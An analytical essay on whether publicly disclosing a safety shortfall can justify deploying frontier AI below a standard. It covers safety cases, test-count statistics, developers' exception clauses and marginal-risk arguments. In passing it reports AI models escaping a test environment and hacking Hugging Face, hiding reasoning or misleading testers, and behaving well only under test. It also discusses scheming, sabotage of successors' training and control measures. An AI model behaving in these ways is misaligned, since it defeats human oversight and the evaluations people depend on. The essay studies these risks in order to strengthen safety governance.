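# Whether disclosing a safety shortfall can justify deploying AI below a safety standard

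## What a safety standard asks for and what it means to fall short

An AI safety standard is the evidence and safeguards that a policy or law requires before anyone may use a model with a given capability in a given way. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models) began publishing such standards for themselves in 2023. The standards respond to the worry that a capable enough model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or might act against its developer's instructions. Nobody can yet tell from a model's design whether it will do any of these things, so developers have to test it. The tests sometimes give worrying results and are often inconclusive.

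Suppose a company has promised to release a model only once it has shown that the model fails seriously in fewer than 1 of every 10,000 tasks. It runs 3,000 test tasks and sees no serious failures, but that is too few tasks to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The company publishes its results, acknowledges the shortfall, and proposes to release the model anyway. It has deceived nobody, but whether its disclosure gives anyone a new reason to accept the release depends largely on what exactly it failed to show.

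### Thresholds and safeguards

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stricter requirements apply. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, nine include conditions for halting a deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

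OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. Under the version OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and it can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the policy does not quantify. Most companies' policies are similarly qualitative; METR names xAI and Magic as the two that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. OpenAI's policy also contains an exception clause that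 lets the company proceed below its own standard under stated conditions.

Tests may not show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers usually report such a borderline capability by writing that they "cannot rule out" the ability. Anthropic explained in a 2024 post that the phrase means a model has set off the tests for a dangerous ability but may still lack it. OpenAI's 2026 flagship model, Astra, was in that position for most of August. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it applied its strictest controls because of that possibility, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

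### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Treating "might" like "does" is a decision about the burden of proof, that is, about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Older industries made that decision long ago. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, and other industries took it up after accidents cast doubt on the idea that following design rules was enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, brought the method to frontier models. A safety case, as they define it, sets out an organised argument, with evidence behind it, for the claim that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It has four parts:

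- the scope, meaning the system and the conditions of use that the argument covers;
- the objectives, meaning what has to be true for the system to count as safe enough;
- the arguments that the objectives hold;
- the evidence for those arguments.

The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. An inconclusive test therefore counts against release.

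A safety case must show that the developer followed its policy. It must also explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable, for instance why a model just under a threshold is safe to release. A company's policy does not provide that explanation by itself. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

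In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The developer therefore formally bears the burden of proof but also judges whether it has met it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This would extend the burden of proof back to the decision to build, where it would also matter a good deal who checks that the developer has met it.

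Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but omit much of the method. Engineers in other fields start the safety case when development begins and revise it until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly argue, once the model exists, that testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engines, by comparison, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and testing is only one step. Without that history, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a release. If they are right, the company in the opening example may lack a record of why it built the model as it did, in addition to the 27,000 tests it is missing.

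OpenAI has since moved towards the earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, recommends structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that the guidelines leave out internal and external deployment. They therefore fill the gap that Feakins and colleagues identified but don't apply to the release decision. Other critics prefer that developers write a risk report, which sets out the evidence for and against danger without having to conclude that the system is safe.

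### Four shortfalls behind one sentence

A shortfall is the gap between what the standard requires and what the developer has shown or put in place. A developer might disclose one by saying, "This model does not yet meet our safety standard." That statement could be true for four different reasons.

A developer may fall short of a safety standard because it has too little evidence that its model is safe. Help Net Security reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (alignment means that a model reliably acts as its developers intend). People who read a disclosure of this kind of shortfall learn that the developer lacks evidence, but they learn very little about the model, which may be entirely safe. More testing could close the gap without any change to the model.

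A model can also fall short because there is positive evidence that it is dangerous. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, and the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anyone who learns of such a finding should raise their estimate of the risk. Repeating the tests will not help much, so the developer has to change the model or restrict what it can reach. Saying that the model does "not yet" meet the standard would be misleading, because it makes a known fault sound like unfinished paperwork.

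A third possibility is a missing safeguard. Anthropic postponed some launches in 2026 because its protections against misuse were too weak, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. The developer may understand such a model perfectly well but lack a filter that holds up under attack, or a reliable way to check who is making a request. Disclosing this kind of shortfall lets careful customers add their own protections, but it also shows attackers which weaknesses to exploit.

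A developer can also fall short by missing a procedure. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of loss of control. A missed procedure is evidence about the company, but it may not make the model more dangerous. Disclosure can sometimes fix this kind of shortfall by itself. If the missed step was publishing an assessment, the developer can complete it by publishing the assessment late, but not by just announcing that it is late.

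One kind of shortfall can also turn into another. In early August, OpenAI lacked the evidence to say whether Astra was Critical. Later evidence showed a dangerous capability, which required stronger safeguards. An accurate disclosure from the first week of August would have been out of date by September 1. A developer that says only that it falls short of a standard lets readers assume the mildest kind of shortfall, so a useful disclosure has to identify the requirement and describe the gap.

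### Which decision, and who hears about it

A model can be safe enough for one use and fall short for another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company trains and tests the model inside closed computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. The research and external deployment stages need dividing further. Research includes both testing, which produces evidence about the model, and further training, which can make the model more dangerous. External deployment can mean general release or limited deployment, either to selected users or with some capabilities blocked.

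Testing a model that falls below the standard has a special justification, because no model would ever meet the standard if developers could not test it first. Testing can still do harm, though. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Further training is harder to justify, since it can increase the ability that the standard covers. An Anthropic spokesperson rejected the argument that internal deployment is safe because the public has no access, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic has since announced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.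 General release needs the strongest justification because it exposes the most people.

The effect of a disclosure also depends on who receives it. Users who read a warning can decide what to entrust to the model, but the warning doesn't protect people harmed by other users. Developers can give a regulator details that would help attackers if made public, but the regulator may not be able to act on them. Buhl and colleagues discuss a scheme in which developers must submit safety cases to a regulator with no power to restrict deployment. Public disclosure lets independent researchers look for mistakes, though it usually includes less detail.

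Many statements about safety would not count as disclosure under any useful definition. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese developers and counted only specific test results tied to a named model, excluding general claims that a company had evaluated its model. It found such results for 31 releases, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those releases had results published at or before launch. Timing matters as much as content because results published after launch cannot inform the decision to launch. The report gave no comparable figure for American developers.

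### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose the standard for the company in the opening example is fewer than 1 serious failure in 10,000 tasks, at 95% confidence. The failure rate is the level of safety. The 95% is the evidential threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be to establish that the system meets that level.

Let p be the model's true rate of serious failure. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no serious failure in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 tasks with no serious failure. With 3,000, it can only claim a bound of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate its standard allows.

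It is tempting to think that 3,000 clean tasks must still be a strong hint. The same formula gives the chance that models with different true failure rates would produce a clean record:

| True rate of serious failure | Clean over 3,000 tasks | Clean over 30,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 74% |

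A model that fails twice as often as the standard permits would, more often than not, complete 3,000 tasks without a failure. The last row gives the developer's best defence, which is that even a model ten times safer than the standard requires has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tasks. A single failure raises the number of tasks needed to about 47,000, so a developer can fall short on test evidence even when its model is as safe as the standard requires.

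Publishing the result leaves the bound at 1 in 1,000, because the bound depends on the number of clean tasks and publishing adds none. If outside researchers read the result and run the other 27,000 tasks without a failure, their tests would lower the bound. Restricting the release, however, reduces the risk directly. At a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 serious failures daily, compared with 100 at the standard's limit. Limiting deployment to 10,000 tasks a day would reduce that to 10.

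Counting clean tests is not practical for catastrophes. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues give an objective of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the same rule, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to show that it met this objective. The developer has to rely instead on evidence about the model's abilities and its safeguards.

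Even the modest claim of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the company wrote 300 tasks and made ten variants of each, and the model passes or fails all ten together, the company effectively has 300 tests and a bound of 1 in 100. Making tests resemble real use is hard when some users will be searching for requests that make the model fail.

The most troublesome assumption is that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, 30,000 test tasks without a failure put no tighter bound on its failure rate in real use than 3,000 do. Anthropic listed models hiding behaviour until deployment among the threats that a safety case for more capable models would have to address. According to IBTimes UK, Axios cited more than two dozen sources when it reported in November 2026 that some internal models had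 concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations during safety tests. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set limits beyond which training stops.

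## Policy clauses that allow a developer to proceed below its standard

Some developers have stated in advance when they may proceed without meeting their own standard. A developer that uses such an exception clause can at least point to a rule it announced before it had a particular model to defend. The rule's value depends on what triggers it, what the developer must show and publish, and who must agree. Publication alone is not enough to justify an exception under the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Some versions make disclosure one of several conditions, while others require it only once the developer has decided to proceed.

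### From an emergency clause to the Seoul commitments

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces the exception clause to this version, where it was very narrow. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could itself help to stop it. Anthropic also promised to consult governments first and to make its case publicly as far as it could.

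Disclosure was therefore one of several conditions, and not a strict one. The emergency provided nearly all of the justification for the exception. A competitor that merely sold a carelessly made product would not have triggered the clause, because a less restricted Anthropic model would not have stopped that competitor.

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also promised to be open about how they did this, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. No clause lets a company proceed with a model that fails the standard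 because it has disclosed the shortfall. Disclosure is a separate duty, which applies whether or not the model meets the standard. The weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds without needing outside approval.

### A rival's conduct as the trigger

Anthropic widened its exception in version 2 of the RSP, which took effect in October 2024. Under the ordinary rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If it could not put the stricter safeguards in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers, but only if those measures gave the same level of assurance as the standard. If it could not do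 that either, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

A footnote covered the case where another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be small. This test was much easier to meet than the one from 2023, because the other developer didn't have to be malicious and Anthropic's model didn't have to help prevent anything. The footnote gave no figure for how small the addition had to be, and no method for establishing that it was small.

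Anthropic attached the footnote to its rules on changing the policy, so lowering the safeguards would presumably have followed the same procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose the change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company. Anthropic would publish the new text before it took effect. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

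Those last two duties follow from the decision. They would have required Anthropic to tell the public that AI in general was dangerous, but not to publish its evidence that its own share of that danger was small, which is the claim most in need of checking.

Anthropic said version 2.2 helped it satisfy the Seoul commitments, but the two texts are hard to reconcile. In Seoul it promised not to deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold, while the footnote let it lower its safeguards because of someone else's actions. The two may be consistent if a company that defines its own threshold can choose to count only the risk it adds. In that case, the Seoul promise binds each signatory only as far as the exceptions in its own policy allow.

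A developer can also avoid needing an exception by changing the requirement. The only substantive change in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, effective on 14 May 2025, was to narrow the security part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of protections. ASL-3 no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with standing access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protections for the first time that same month. It published its reasons for narrowing the requirement, chiefly that the few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk in question. That may well be correct, but a developer can use an amendment like this to turn a shortfall into compliance without a rival, an emergency or any acknowledgement of overall risk.

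### Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 builds the comparison with rivals into its thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If a freely available model already enables the scenario, a new model with the same ability arguably does not uniquely enable it and so may never reach the threshold. Meta would then have no shortfall to disclose. Under the other policies, a developer that relies on its rivals' conduct has to lower a requirement, which usually leaves some trace, whereas Meta could apply the same reasoning within an ordinary risk assessment.

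In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This is broader than an exception clause because it has no specific trigger and no test that the developer must pass. Google DeepMind also aimed to share information with government authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Finding such a risk would lead to this disclosure, which would go to governments and might not reach the public.

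OpenAI wrote the most demanding of the 2025 clauses. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first do the following:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
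- acknowledge publicly that it is making the adjustment;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Disclosure is thus one of several conditions OpenAI must meet to satisfy the clause. OpenAI also has to acknowledge publicly that it has changed its own requirements, whereas under Anthropic's footnote, Anthropic would have acknowledged the general level of risk. As with other decisions under the framework, OpenAI does not need anyone outside the company to agree to the adjustment.

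The condition about staying more protective is the most interesting of the four, because outsiders can partly check it by attacking both systems and comparing the results. However, the level of protection it requires depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has none, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with very weak ones, and only the judgement about overall risk would prevent this. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, so the clause may no longer apply in this form.

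### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies could set the pace. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of safeguards and would lower them only if competitors didn't match them. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower level and will go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

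The clearest example is a row of the table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It covers models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security roughly at Level 4 on a scale devised by the research institute RAND, which means protection against theft by states. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, apply them to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

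A model could therefore cross that capability threshold, lack the recommended safeguards and still comply fully with Anthropic's policy. Under version 2, this gap would have been a shortfall, and Anthropic would have needed its footnote to proceed. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3, it promised that its risk reports would address any gaps between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry.

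Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. Each report must estimate the risk each threat still poses after safeguards, state whether the company believes it has crossed the thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally give final approval. Two more rules apply when Anthropic argues from marginal risk, which it defines as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose.

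Under the first rule, if Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead "based partly on a marginal risk analysis", its report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits come from keeping its models in use or advancing further;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

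Under the second rule, if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. In version 2, the board only had to consult the Trust.

Anthropic's policy requires extra discussion if a decision relies "partly" on an argument from marginal risk, but extra approvals only if the argument plays "a major role". The policy does not say who decides whether the role is major. It also sets no limit on the marginal risk itself. OpenAI has to find that its adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, but Anthropic only has to discuss the risk it adds and obtain the approvals.

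To proceed, Anthropic must write the analysis and, where marginal risk is central, get approval from the board and the Trust, but publication may come later. A risk report can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. If Anthropic concludes that a model in internal deployment poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It then reviews in the next risk report whether the decision to deploy the model internally was reasonable. When Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model to the public, it must publish an analysis at that time.

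Version 3 also makes Anthropic's requirements stricter in two situations that depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic has, or will imminently develop, a model that meets its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information about competitors to tell whether these conditions are met.

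According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode charged that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Williams and Freund think the loss is real but smaller than it looks, because the footnote had already made the old commitment conditional. They worry mainly that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have drawn public scrutiny, and pausing would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubt that Anthropic would provoke the same reaction by calling the risk unacceptable in a risk report while still defending deployment.

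Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it remains free to stop voluntarily. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to meet higher standards it had set itself. The delay shows that a company can hold back when no clause requires it, but outsiders cannot rely on a choice the company can reverse.

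### Moving the threshold

Anthropic amended version 3 four times between April and July 2026, and three of those amendments changed a capability threshold. The threshold for automated AI research was especially hard to define. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. A doubled rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by 9, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

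The July amendment also covers the case where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend could simply continue. The reasoning is defensible, since the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration, but the decision also makes it harder for a model to trigger the stricter rules. Anthropic recorded the change publicly, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on it.

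Within months, there was disagreement about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By then Anthropic was considering another update to the RSP to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging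 Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where Anthropic's research is heading.

Anthropic's obligations depend on whether a model already crosses the threshold or is only expected to. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a significantly redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If only expected models cross it, that duty may not apply yet. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead extends to models it will imminently develop, but requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to find such evidence. A developer can therefore announce that it has met its most serious threshold without triggering either rule.

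### The arithmetic of a small addition

Both Anthropic's old footnote and OpenAI's clause rely on the argument from marginal risk. According to this argument, once someone else has made the world more dangerous, a developer may as well proceed below its own standard, because doing so adds only slightly to the danger, while holding back would deprive everyone of its model's benefits.

If each below-standard release independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe after n releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That chance is 7.8% after four releases and 9.6% after five, so the developer making the fifth release can truthfully report that it added only 1.8 percentage points.

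The first developer adds 2 percentage points to the total 9.6% risk of catastrophe, and the fifth adds 1.8. The fifth adds slightly less only because an earlier model might already have caused a catastrophe. Its model is almost exactly as dangerous as it would have been if the other four developers had never existed. Each of the five could make its own addition look modest by comparing it with the total. Five boards that would all reject a 9.6% risk could therefore each approve a risk of about 2% and together produce that total.

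The argument does much better when the releases share a cause. Suppose that a capable attacker appears with probability q, and that any one model gives the attacker the necessary help with probability r. The chance of catastrophe after n releases is then q × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ). In each row of the table, a single release on its own carries a 2% risk:

| How far the risks overlap | Second release adds | Fifth release adds | Total after five |
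|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (q = 100%, r = 2%) | 1.96 points | 1.8 points | 9.6% |
| Partly (q = 10%, r = 20%) | 1.6 points | 0.8 points | 6.7% |
| Completely (q = 2%, r = 100%) | 0 points | 0 points | 2.0% |

In the last row, every model would help the attacker equally well, so the attacker needs only one. A developer in that position can fairly argue that withholding its own model would not stop the attacker.

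### Which risks overlap

Misuse is the risk that comes closest to overlapping completely between two developers' models. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a known pathogen, a second model with the same knowledge may add almost no risk. This holds only if the rival's model is as helpful for the task, available to the same people and poorly protected, and stays that way. A rival that has published its model's weights cannot recall them, but one that offers its model only through its own servers can repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. The second model would then be the attacker's only option, and the risk it adds would rise from zero to 2 points.

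Partial overlap is probably more common. Two developers' filters fail in different ways, so an attacker refused by one model can try the other. Each additional model raises the attacker's odds of success, but by less than the one before.

Theft of model weights also falls somewhere in between. A thief needs only one company's weights, so a second badly guarded company adds little risk if the first is already easy to steal from. It adds more if different thieves can reach different companies.

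The risk of a developer losing control of its own model hardly overlaps with the same risk at other companies. Anthropic's current policy describes models that sabotage an AI company from within, for instance by manipulating how it trains their successors. Each model has access to its own company's systems, and one company's unreliable model does not make another's any safer. The risks could overlap if the companies' training methods produced the same hidden fault, but a developer would need evidence of that before claiming that its model adds less risk. Without that evidence, the first row of the table applies and the argument from marginal risk fails.

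With some risks, one developer's decision changes what the others do. If the fifth release leads the other four developers to relax their safeguards, and each one's risk rises from 2% to 3%, the total risk becomes 1 − 0.97⁴ × 0.98, or 13.2%. The fifth release would then have added 5.5 percentage points, nearly three times its own 2% risk. Exception clauses make this more likely, because one developer's use of an exception can trigger another's.

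The best argument for proceeding, which Anthropic makes, is that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer pauses while others move forward. In the example, if the fifth developer held back and its customers' move to the other four raised each rival's risk from 2% to 2.5%, the total risk would be 9.6%, the same as if the fifth developer had released its model. Holding back would increase the danger only if each rival's risk rose by more than half a percentage point. A developer that relies on this argument therefore has to estimate what its rivals would do in its absence, which is harder than estimating its own model's risk. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

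Another problem is that if each developer compares its new model with those already available, every increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing. Anthropic's capability thresholds avoid this by using a fixed baseline. In version 2.2 of its policy, it measured help with weapons against what people could find online in 2023, explicitly to see how much risk current models were creating. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 still refers to the best models of 2023. The marginal-risk clause has no fixed baseline, so Anthropic compares a model with what was available in 2023 to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards, but with what is available today to decide whether going without them is acceptable.

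### The incentive to find a small number

Williams and Freund object that a clause like Anthropic's old footnote rewards a developer for arguing that its own addition to the risk is small, even when it isn't. The table suggests this would be easy, because a developer could report its model's 2% risk honestly and still put its addition anywhere between 0 and 1.8 points, depending on how much overlap it assumed. There is no record of past catastrophes to show how much overlap to assume. The developer would also be making claims about rivals' safeguards, which it knows much less about than its own.

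One remedy is to require more approvals, as Anthropic did in version 3 of its policy. A board and an outside trust are harder to satisfy than a chief executive alone, especially if the trustees do not profit from the release. But the company's own staff write the risk report that the board and the trust approve. External review would help more if it were completed before they saw the report. Anthropic aims to do this eventually, but for now it asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, which the board and the trust receive at about the same time.

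Publishing the comparison with competitors could also help, because rivals know the facts about their own safeguards and have a reason to correct a company that wrongly calls them poor. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival goes further by replacing part of an unverifiable probability estimate with something outsiders can test. This requirement works best for misuse. It does little for loss of control, since five developers could each be slightly more careful than the worst one and still run five nearly independent risks.

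Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and explained why. Williams and Freund prefer this because they consider it more honest than keeping the promise and then arguing a way around it. Dropping the promise removes one temptation, because Anthropic no longer needs an exception to fall short of what it recommends to the industry. However, the marginal-risk rules in version 3, which require extra analysis and extra votes, apply only if Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high. Anthropic's incentive to argue that it adds little risk has therefore been partly replaced by an incentive to argue that the total risk is low.

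Outsiders can at least examine that total more easily, because it doesn't depend on guesses about what rivals would do without the developer. METR had access to non-public data when it reviewed Anthropic's August report. It agreed with the company about the level of risk but disagreed about the threshold. Its review appeared almost four months after the date of the models it assessed.

A clause could weaken both incentives by requiring the developer to publish two figures: the risk its own release adds, and the total risk if every developer in its position did the same. Anthropic already promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited, but it has not promised to work out what would happen if its competitors followed its example.

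## Proof of safety or an honest account of the risk

Some safety researchers expect that developers will normally fall short of their safety standards once AI is powerful enough to be seriously dangerous, whereas a developer that relies on an exception clause treats a shortfall as unusual. If these researchers are right, a developer that must prove its model safe will either stop for years or write a bad proof, and an honest account of the danger may be the most that outsiders can get. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the companies, has made this argument, and Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who led the drafting of version 3 of its RSP, has made a related one.

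### Why Greenblatt expects the proof to fail

In January 2025 Greenblatt asked whether companies could make what he calls a high-assurance safety case. A company would have to show that its AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He suggested capping this risk at 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He gave frontier companies less than a 20% chance of making such a case if, within four years, they built AI that outperformed top human experts at nearly all cognitive work.

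His first reason is that the company would have to secure its model weights against the highest-priority hacking operations of the most capable states. He thinks no company is likely to achieve this in four years, particularly without crippling its own productivity.

The other reason is scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims and behaves well only to avoid discovery. Greenblatt sees a 15% chance that all the evidence turns out so favourable that he would lower his estimate of scheming to about 3%. Even then, the developer would have to reduce the risk roughly twelvefold to reach 0.25%. Some of the reduction could come from control, meaning precautions that stop a scheming model from doing harm. But he sees perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction from control is infeasible for a company that wants to stay competitive, and about a 25% chance that even a fourfold reduction is.

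Earlier AI systems could help by speeding up safety research. Greenblatt estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, they would add six years' worth of work. Five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times faster, and the developer would first have to show that those systems were not sabotaging the research.

These numbers are one researcher's estimates, and the conclusion depends a good deal on the 0.25% limit. Greenblatt thinks a safety case for a 5% limit would be more feasible, though it would probably still need security against attacks by states. Another point in his argument doesn't depend on these estimates. A model can have an 80% chance of being safe without anybody being able to show that it is safe, so a company may be unable to make a safety case even when its model is safe.

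Greenblatt also expects that companies would not stop, because a pause long enough to complete the safety case would probably last many years and a company that paused would lose its place at the frontier. He guesses that companies would continue even if they believed this created a 5% chance of existential catastrophe each year, although some would probably pause if their leaders put the risk above 50%.

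### What he would have developers publish

If a company cannot prove safety and will not stop, its safety case can only make it look better or worse. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published by the group he works for, Greenblatt worries about what this does to the people who write it. Their job is to argue that the model is safe, so they look for evidence that it is. He would rather have them write a risk report, which should contain the strongest evidence on both sides. It would cover:

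- how well the company has kept its safety commitments;
- incidents, including misbehaviour by models, security breaches and mistakes that could become more dangerous later;
- interviews with employees about the risks and the capabilities they expect;
- dangers that the company lacks the evidence to rule out.

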